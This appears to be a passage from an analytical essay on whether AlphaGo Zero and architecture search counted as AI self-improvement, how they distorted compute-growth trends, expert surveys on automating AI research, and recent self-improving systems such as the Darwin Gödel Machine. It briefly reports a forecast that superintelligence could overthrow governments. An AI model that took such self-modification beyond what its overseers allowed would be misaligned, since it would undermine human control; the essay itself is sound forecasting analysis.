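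In the reply, as in his post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky did not treat the leap in Go as self-improvement. But he also asked why an "AGI Zero" could not overtake people at scientific investigation as AlphaGo Zero had at Go. AlphaGo Zero does refute the claim that a single system can never outdo what a civilisation has built up over centuries. It is much weaker evidence about research, because the rules of Go supply both the question and the list of options, which people had to supply themselves in the NASNet search.

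## Did self-play and architecture search distort the measured growth of computing power?

Forecasters could also take a growth rate from the systems of 2017 without believing anything about self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the training compute of the largest AI projects had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, compared with every two years under Moore's law. AlphaGo Zero was at the top of the chart. Three of the other 14 systems also used self-play or architecture search: AlphaZero, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, and Zoph and Le's 2016 search.

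Treating such runs as typical of AI is a different mistake from calling a system self-improving. Someone who understood how AlphaGo Zero worked could still fit a misleading trend line through its training compute, and OpenAI's post didn't describe any of these systems as improving itself.

### Eighteen doublings in 61 months

OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. The chart starts in 2012 with systems such as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. Two graphics cards trained AlexNet in under a week, using about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's total as 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

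That is a rise of about 340,000 times, or just over 18 doublings. Just under 61 months separate the two systems, so each doubling took about 3.3 months. OpenAI got its figure of 3.4 months by fitting a line through all the points, but using only the first and last points gives nearly the same result. The post originally gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* recorded and some forecasts use.

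The estimates are rough; OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. It counted a network's operations where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their rated speed. Because the rise was so large, a threefold error at one end changes the doubling time by only about a third of a month.

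### Why they used so much

Generating the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run took about nine trillion passes through its network, if games lasted 200 moves. ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition network, went through its 1.2 million training photographs 128 times. That is under half a billion passes, even if each training pass counts as three because the program also has to work out the weight updates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* likewise attributes most of the compute behind AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero to simulating games.

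OpenAI estimated that training the 12,800 networks in Zoph and Le's search took a total of 22 petaflop/s-days, or an average of about 0.0017 per network. AlexNet, which came five years before the last systems on OpenAI's chart, used about three times as much.

OpenAI set out to measure the compute used "to train a single model", but the architecture search trained many. OpenAI included the search's trials on its chart because a program had run them. It counted only one training run for each hand-designed network, even though engineers also train many trial versions when they design a network by hand.

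### The trend without them

Removing the four systems that used self-play or architecture search leaves eleven. OpenAI listed the compute for ten of them. GoogLeNet's compute figure and most of the dates come from Epoch AI's public dataset *Training cluster size*.

| System | Published | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | June 2012 | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | November 2013 | 0.0062 |
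| DQN (Atari games) | December 2013 | 0.000027 |
| VGG | September 2014 | 0.098 |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 0.085 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.017 |
| DeepSpeech2 | December 2015 | 0.30 |
| ResNet | December 2015 | 0.12 |
| Google's neural translation system | September 2016 | 79 |
| Xception | October 2016 | 5.0 |

Exponential growth becomes a straight line if y is the logarithm (base 10) of the compute and x is the date in years. The slope of the best-fitting line is

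Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 20.24 / 21.67 = 0.934

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Compute therefore grew by 10^0.934, or 8.6 times, a year. Since doubling adds 0.301 to the logarithm, it took 12 × 0.301 / 0.934 = 3.9 months.

So the unusual runs shortened the doubling time by roughly half a month. AlphaGo Zero did most of this. Adding it to the 11 systems gives 3.3 months, while adding only the architecture search gives 3.7. (OpenAI's post doesn't list values for AlphaZero or the Dota program.)

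Other choices affect the estimate at least as much. Dropping DQN, which used very little compute for its time, lengthens the doubling time from 3.9 months to 4.4. OpenAI also had to guess how much more compute the commercial version of the translation system used than the research version, and multiplied by 32. Without that factor, the doubling time is 4.5 months. With so few points, the 95% range runs from about 2.5 to 9 months, which easily includes OpenAI's figure.

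Excluding AlphaGo Zero changes the headline number far more than the doubling time. The largest remaining system is the translation system, which used roughly 14,000 times AlexNet's compute, compared with 300,000 times for AlphaGo Zero.

Self-play also makes it unclear which operations to count. Epoch AI's dataset lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, little more than one petaflop/s-day. Spread over 5,000 chips for the four hours AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish, that would be about 1.5 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly the rated speed of one of AlexNet's graphics cards, so the entry probably covers only the training of the network, not the games.

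### The same run later made growth look slow

An unusually large training run at the end of a trend makes the trend steeper and later growth look slow by comparison. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have taken around 100 times the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

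Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero but 46 times as much as Google's translation system less than four years earlier. The increase since the translation system is equivalent to a doubling every eight months. Growth had slowed, though much less than the comparison with AlphaGo Zero suggests.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's self-play program for StarCraft II, provided one of the few reasons to think that the trend was still on track. In the discussion of Lyzhov's post, a reader cited an earlier estimate that training it took 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That estimate was based on 600 agents each training for 14 days, but Lyzhov thought that the 14 days covered the whole group. Lyzhov estimated 2 × 10²³ from DeepMind's later paper, and another reader corrected this to 6 × 10²² because Lyzhov had confused chips with boards. The first and last estimates differ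 by a factor of 40.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger sample of 123 notable systems and fitted lines to the logarithms of their compute. To test how much uncertainty affected the results, they refitted the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data, multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They treated AlphaGo and other systems that used unusually large amounts of compute as a separate "large-scale" trend that began in late 2015, when companies started spending far more on flagship projects.

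| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known results | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| The same, without self-play and architecture search | 11 | 2012–2016 | 3.9 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all | 31 | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, without large-scale systems | 24 | 2012–2017 | 4.5 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all | 93 | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months |
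| Epoch AI | Leading language models | since 2020 | about 5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues' results are close to OpenAI's for the years OpenAI had studied. Extending the period changes the measured growth more than removing the compute-heavy systems does. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain the difference by two separate trends, but admitted that they had first picked out the large-scale systems by eye and were not confident in the distinction.

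They also looked only at systems that had set a record for compute. From 2016 to 2022, the compute used by these systems doubled every 7.5 months, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With the two included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in the paper's table but a year in its text. Removing the two increases the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because later systems no longer have to beat AlphaGo Zero to count.

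In 2024, Epoch AI examined the systems that had ranked among the ten largest when they came out. It left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because they "single-handedly warp the trend". Excluding them raised the measured growth in compute after 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the best summary of recent growth. Its most recent figure, from 2026, is about five times a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six.

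### Forecasts that used the figure

OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its chart. In the post, it credited architecture search and the method behind AlphaGo Zero with helping to raise the limits on training compute in 2016 and 2017, "at least for some applications". It also listed important results that had used very little compute, including the transformer, which at 0.089 petaflop/s-days had needed less than VGG three years earlier. OpenAI warned that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, and that cost and physics would eventually stop it. But it thought the trend could continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to confidently rule that out in the short term.

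In 2018, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives about the growth in compute, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years," according to Carey. Compute that doubled every 3.4 months for five more years would have grown by a factor of about 200,000. GPT-4, the largest known system when it came out in March 2023, used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

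Carey was more sceptical and estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. He assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest training run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and 1% of US GDP in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years.

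Carey also asked what AI might be able to do by then. By a middling estimate, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take seven million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about 3.5 years. The second milestone came from AlphaGo Zero, which had needed about 2.5 million games of self-play to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that is some 300 years of play, and the trend would allow a brain simulation of that length 14 months after the first milestone. The same self-play run also supplied the forecast's starting point and helped set its rate of growth.

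Carey made clear that these dates depended on the trend continuing and that nobody knew which milestone mattered for general AI. Compute then grew much more slowly than that trend. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, still short of the first milestone.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel objected to Brockman's use of the data as evidence that powerful AI was near. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would reach its limits sooner. Similarly, people usually see rapidly rising spending on drug research as a bad sign for future progress. Garfinkel also noted that the chart covers only the best-funded projects, so it may be a poor guide to the computing power available to most talented researchers.

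Both readings depend on the assumption that progress in AI generally requires the amount of compute shown on the chart. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went to playing games of Go, so it is weak evidence for either a hopeful or a pessimistic view of what more compute would achieve in other areas.

In *AI and Compute*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month trend to show that it could not last. If it continued, training the largest model would cost more than the output of the US economy by June 2026, or by May 2027 even if the price of computation halved every two years. They wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by their own calculation it implied a model trained with 20,000 petaflop/s-days of computation by the day GPT-3 came out, more than five times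 what GPT-3 used.

Removing the unusual runs would have only partly corrected such projections. Extended to March 2023, Lohn and Musser's trend line overshoots GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 80. A line through only the 11 other systems still overshoots it by a factor of about 15. On a logarithmic scale, most of the error comes from extending a few years of very fast growth rather than from including the unusual runs.

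Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate could not last. They also expected researchers to rely less on computing power, and advised governments to invest in talented people rather than simply outspend rivals on hardware. But growth was still very fast after it slowed. The computing power used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in the 61 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a period as long as the one between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero on the chart.

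## Did the results of 2017 change forecasts of automated AI research?

Repeated surveys of AI researchers best fit the possibility that the results of 2017 made little difference to forecasts, perhaps because forecasters were looking at other things. The surveys could easily miss a small effect, though, and it may have gone in either direction. Forecasters might have expected automated AI research too soon if they believed that AI was already improving itself, or too late if they gave up on the idea after watching architecture search become a way of choosing layer sizes.

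### Before AlphaGo Zero

The best baseline is the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). It went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They answered in May and June 2016, before AlphaGo Zero and before Zoph and Le's first architecture search, but after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that March. One question mentioned that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. The survey is therefore a baseline for AlphaGo Zero and NASNet, but its answers already include any effect of the first AlphaGo.

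Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. A job counted as taken over once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The questionnaire for a later wave, from AI Impacts (2022), includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it didn't matter whether employers would use the machines.

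In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), half the respondents estimated when the AI researcher's job would be automated, and the other half estimated the probability of this happening within a given number of years. The median answers in the first group were 25 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. In the second group, the medians were 0% within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50. The median estimate for 2066 was therefore 50% in the first group and 10% in the second, and the only difference was how the question was put.

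When Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer, respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe gave AI research an even chance of being automated within 80 years. The figure was 109 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 124 for those in North America. For truck driving, the three groups' forecasts ranged from 10 to 13 years.

These dates are very late, and respondents gave them before architecture search had disappointed anyone. They also conflict with estimates of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for that was 40 years, ten years sooner than for AI research alone. AI research consists of tasks, so automating it can't take longer than automating all tasks. One explanation is that researchers think of more obstacles when they picture a particular job, especially their own. When respondents in 2023 named a job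 they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical".

### Three waves compared

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. The table combines the 2016 results with those from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which reports the 2023 survey. The numbers in brackets show how many people answered each question.

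| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 (259) | 2060 (461) | 2047 (1,714) |
| Even chance that machines can do every job | 2138 (97) | 2164 (202) | 2116 (774) |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Chance of much faster technological progress within 2 years of machines doing every task | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
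| The same, within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |

The first two rows of forecasts are averages over all the respondents' probability curves, and the last three are medians.

The results of 2017 do not seem to have changed many researchers' minds. The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, when NASNet was already five years old.

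The journal version of the 2023 paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that respondents in the later survey waves expected the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than respondents in the 2016 wave had, but expected the job of AI researcher to be automated earlier. This counts against the idea that disappointment with AutoML pushed forecasts later, because failed hopes for a tool that designs neural networks should have affected expectations about AI researchers before expectations about retail salespeople.

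Much of the change in forecasts came too late for architecture search to be the probable cause, though the surveys can't rule it out. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for an even chance of automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier, with a 95% range of 9 to 35. That figure covers only respondents who gave dates and leaves out the most extreme answers. Language models that write code are a more likely cause of the shift than an image network from 2017.

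Opinions about an intelligence explosion hardly changed. Survey respondents rated how likely it was that an argument for one was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in under five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast.

| Chance that the argument is correct | 2016 | 2022 |
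|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 25% | 20% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 26% |
| 41–60% | 22% | 21% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 26% |
| 81–100% | 12% | 7% |

The share of respondents who gave the argument at least a 41% chance rose from 51% to 54%. With samples of this size, random variation would often produce a three-point gap. More people called the argument likely in 2022, but fewer were nearly sure of it. That pattern would be odd if the press had persuaded researchers that the explosion had begun.

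### The survey of 2019

The best-timed survey took place in late 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero and before GPT-3. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports usable forecasts from 296 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. These researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when its answers were analysed in the same way.

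The 2019 target was easier, however. The new respondents forecast when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, whereas the 2016 survey had required every task. People should expect an easier target to be reached sooner, so the nearly unchanged date might mean that forecasts had become slightly more pessimistic.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original question to people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 they could match, the date for an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076. Of all the survey results, this comes closest to directly supporting the disappointment theory, because the same people became more pessimistic while architecture search was losing to random baselines. But the sample was so small that the change isn't statistically significant. The question also covered AI in general, so disappointment with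 self-driving cars or chatbots could explain the change just as well.

Other forecasts in the 2019 survey became much more optimistic. Respondents expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect progress in language processing with transformers.

### Why the surveys can't isolate a cause

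Each wave of the survey mostly reached different people, so the average forecast can shift even if nobody changes their mind. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. In a survey of only these two groups, if the share who had studied in Asia rose from 30% to 50%, the simple average would fall from about 61 years to 52 with every individual forecast unchanged.

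The forecast year also depends on the averaging method. Grace and colleagues got 2061 from the 2016 answers, while Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers with a method that gives less weight to extreme forecasts. That three-year difference is larger than the change in the forecast between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The average forecast can also stay flat because opposite effects cancel out, for example if AlphaGo Zero made half the researchers expect automated research ten years sooner and AutoML made the other half expect it ten years later. An experiment could have separated these effects by giving a random half of the respondents an accurate account of both systems before they answered. Comparing the same people over time helps less, because other developments in AI also change their views.

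The surveys are a particularly weak test of the misreading's effect, because their respondents publish in the field and could read the papers. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Headlines about self-replicating AI might have affected investors, officials or voters without changing these researchers' forecasts.

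The 2016 survey shows one sign of overoptimism, but only for narrow tasks. Later waves put 15 of 18 such tasks from the 2016 survey further in the future. In 2016, for example, respondents expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in less than six years. Researchers who answered two months after the match with Lee Sedol may have been unusually hopeful, or they may have underestimated robotics.

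For harder intellectual work, researchers seem instead to have expected progress to be too slow. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's models solved one three years later. A single early success doesn't prove that a 50% forecast was wrong, but it makes it hard to argue that the excitement of 2017 had made researchers too optimistic.

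### What forecasting models use as evidence

The reasoning behind a forecast is easier to inspect when it comes from a model with explicit inputs. The best-known model of its time was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative AI might need by comparing it with the human brain, a human childhood and all of evolution, then asked when somebody could afford that much. An exaggerated compute trend could affect such a model through its assumptions about spending, but a belief that AlphaGo Zero improved itself would not change any of the comparisons.

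Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added the feedback loop. As training compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in AI research, which speeds up further progress. The result depends heavily on how much more compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate the first fifth. Architecture search is a partly automated task, but its results can't show how large that gap is.

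*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, refers to self-play when it describes a future coding system that trains by amplification and distillation, the loop that Christiano had recognised in AlphaGo Zero. It gives AlphaGo as a precedent, which is accurate because the passage is about how to train a very capable program. The intelligence explosion in the scenario has a different source. According to Web Directions' *AI 2027*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, AI agents that are good at coding speed up their own research, and algorithmic progress eventually runs between 5 and 1,000 times as fast.

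More recent arguments centre on a "software-only singularity", which Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. Better AIs use these more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. The loop might continue through many orders of magnitude before it runs out, and compress perhaps ten years of progress into six months.

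Whether it would run that far depends on how much extra research effort helps when the number of chips stays the same. The 2016 survey contains a rough estimate. It asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half the researcher effort, and the median of 71 answers was 30% less. If progress is proportional to effort raised to some power α, then

0.5^α = 0.7, so α = log 0.7 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.51

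On this estimate, ten times the effort would make progress about 3.3 times as fast, and a tenfold speedup would take nearly 90 times the effort. A company able to run thousands of copies of an AI researcher might increase effort that much. But the respondents were thinking about halving a human workforce, and the formula may not hold for such a large increase. It also covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether the gains would compound.

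These calculations base the argument for acceleration on compute, coding ability and the returns to research. Self-play appears in them as a training method, and none of them depends on a program having already improved itself in 2017.

### Forecasts in late 2026

By 2025, many people at the leading laboratories took the subject seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. They were selected for interview, so 20 out of 25 isn't comparable with the percentages in the large surveys.

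Some of the people involved in 2017 are also involved now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Clune, Davidson and Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo Zero. The trading firm Jane Street, which hosted Yudkowsky and Hanson's debate in 2011, planned a new discussion of the intelligence explosion for October 2026, with Erdil and Kokotajlo on the panel, according to a sponsor's note in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*. These links show that interest in the question has lasted, but they don't show that anyone's current forecast relies on evidence from AlphaGo Zero or NASNet.

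The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI forecast in 2026. On an earlier episode of the Limitless Podcast, he had given a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within months. He expected AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

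His reasons were AI's recent, sudden success in mathematics and the fact that AI already seems to be speeding up work inside the laboratories. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

A reader who uses AI at work objected that this was "not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He also rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. His forecast could therefore be right even if AI gives disappointing results in many offices, as long as AI research is easier to automate than the jobs there.

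Erdil is more cautious, though his forecast has also moved earlier. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades. By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. He put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

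Both considered the risk serious enough to need a plan. They disagree mostly about how far the feedback would go with a fixed supply of chips. No result from 2017 could settle that question, because neither system improved itself recursively.

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff when he argued with Yudkowsky in 2021. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's new view, which is that without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. This doesn't by itself mean that Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's model, because a takeoff can be gradual and still be close to its end.

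### Is mathematics the new Go?

Patel's argument from mathematics partly resembles the inference people drew from Go in 2017. In both cases, an AI does astonishingly well in a field where a computer can check the answer, and an observer expects similar success in a field where checking is harder.

| | Go | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Winning under fixed rules | Proving a stated claim | Building a more capable or cheaper model |
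| Who supplies the options? | The rules list every legal move | The system invents the steps | The system invents the experiments |
| How reliable is the check? | Exact | Exact, once the proof is in a formal language | Noisy, and sometimes misleading |
| What does a check cost? | Almost nothing | Little | Anything from minutes to months of computing |
| Can the system do other work? | No | Yes | Yes |

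The last row contains the best reason to think Patel isn't repeating the old mistake. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so anyone drawing conclusions about AI research had to imagine a different system. The models that prove theorems can also write programs and run experiments, and their developers already use them to build the next ones. Mathematics also lacks the short list of legal moves that made Go suitable for AlphaGo Zero's search.

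Toby Ord has objected that proof is only part of mathematics. In a passage Patel quotes, Ord writes that there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that this ability matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe works, rather than to understand something as mathematicians do. Trying thousands of unglamorous ideas would add little to mathematics but could be extremely valuable to a company training models.

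His example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of his, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, since several groups had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. If important inventions often consist of known ideas that nobody has combined, a persistent system with a wide knowledge of the literature should find more of them. Google's controller couldn't have done this in 2017 because, unlike a language model, it could only combine parts from a fixed list.

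The example benefits from hindsight, though. A thousand known ideas make 499,500 pairs, and in 2015 nobody could have known which pair to try. Good judgement would eliminate most of them, but somebody would still have to test the rest.

AI research differs most from mathematics in testing. Suppose a system produces 10,000 promising ideas. If they are formal proofs that take a minute each to check, 1,000 processors can check them all in ten minutes. If they are training methods that each need eight chips for a day, 1,000 chips will take 80 days. The results may also be wrong, since a method that helps a small model can fail on a large one. ENAS failed in a similar way when it ranked designs by scores that took little compute but had little to do with the designs' real quality.

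The experts' forecasts don't resolve this. In 2023, they expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper in 19 years, eight years before it solved a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. If they had the order right, automated AI research should already be within reach. But they were so wrong about when AI would solve such a problem that their ordering deserves little trust. Also, a paper good enough for a conference may do nothing to improve the next model.

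METR's finding is more useful than any of these analogies, because it concerns AI research itself. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2017, when the only measured gains were in playing Go and in the accuracy of finished networks. But the finding is limited to tasks where people have already decided what to work on and how to recognise success. Doubling the speed of those tasks is also far less than making ten years' progress in six months, so Patel and Erdil can both accept the finding and still disagree about what comes next.

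## Do the AI research systems of 2025 and 2026 close the loop?

Some of these systems do close the loop, but the gains from doing so have so far been either small or hard to measure. The newer systems use large language models to write code, so they can try changes that Google's controller could not express. The five tests that separated AlphaGo Zero from architecture search also apply to them.

| System | What changes? | Does the product become the improver? | Who sets the goal and the options? | Do gains compound? | How far does the skill reach? |
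|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code that people give it | Slightly: it speeds up the training of its own models | People set the goal; the model writes the options | Yes, but very slowly | Any problem with an automatic test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Yes, except for the language model | People set the goal and the selection process | For a while | Programming |
| Absolute Zero | The model's weights | Partly: it writes its own exercises | People set the kinds of exercise; the model writes them | Within a run | Programming and mathematics |
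| ASI-Arch | Designs for part of a language model | No | People set the goal; the model writes the options | No | One family of designs |
| Autoresearch | One training program | No | People set the goal; the model writes the options | No | Training small language models |

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each version of the code. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from a database, uses a language model to change them, runs the results and keeps the versions with the best scores. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the system uses two Gemini models, a faster one that produces many ideas and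 a stronger one that produces fewer but better ideas.

The language models learn nothing from the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which builds on an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, notes that all the discovery happens while already trained models are running. AlphaEvolve's results were still broad by the standards of 2017. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

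One result fed back into AlphaEvolve itself, which runs on Gemini. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up this work. Google DeepMind reports that this made one kernel, a small routine that runs over and over, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Dividing the 1% saving in training time by the reduction in the kernel's running time gives the kernel's share of the total. If the 23% is a cut in running time, that share was 1/23, or about 4.3%. If it is an increase in speed, the running time fell by about 19%, and the share was about 5.3%. Either way, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time.

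This is a closed loop, because Gemini models found the change and Google used it to train Gemini models. But a 1% saving allows roughly 1% more training. The training compute of leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, which means it grows by 1% in a little over two days.

Suppose, generously, that a model with 1% more training is 1% better at finding savings, and that every round offers a target as good as the last. The second round then saves 1.01% instead of 1%. After ten rounds the savings add up to about 10.5%, compared with 10% without feedback. Efficiency would double after 70 rounds, which would take 35 years if each round needs a new generation of models and Google trains two generations a year. So when the first gain is this small, r can be 1 or even slightly higher without causing anything like an explosion.

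The supply of equally good targets is also unlikely to last. Novikov said the team looked for pieces whose acceleration would have "as much impact as possible", so the best ones probably went first. The labour saved could matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments. This saving helps the whole research operation, and the 1% figure doesn't include it.

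### An agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof that each change to its code will help. Nobody knows how to prove this about a useful program, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), co-written by Jeff Clune, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model and the software around it: the prompts, the tools for opening and editing files, and the order of the agent's steps. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify a copy of its own software. The new agent joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, because otherwise it couldn't produce a successor.

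Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. A version in which the agent doing the modifying never changed did worse. Comparing the two versions is more informative than the rise in score, because it measures what closing the loop contributed.

So the Darwin Gödel Machine reaches level 3, and it gained much more from its loop than a compiler gains from compiling itself. But two parts of it are fixed. The agents rewrite the software around the language model but not the model's weights, and *Darwin Godel Machine* explicitly defines an agent's own code to exclude the process that chooses parents and fills the archive. Better tools can help a model use more of its ability, but once the tools are good, further progress requires a better model, which someone else must train.

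The design also relies on a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that an agent better at fixing faults in software is also better at improving its own code. This is plausible, since both tasks are programming, but it may not hold reliably, and later work tries to avoid depending on it. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that covers an agent and all its descendants. A mediocre agent whose descendants perform well therefore ranks above a good agent whose descendants do not. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task.

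### Self-play without a board

AlphaGo Zero could produce its own training data because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one language model to write and solve exercises, each involving a program, an input and an output. Running the programs provides a similar check.

Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3, so that 4 becomes 11. The model can hide any one of the three parts:

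- **The output.** Given the program and 4, work out 11.
- **The input.** Given the program and 11, find a number that produces it.
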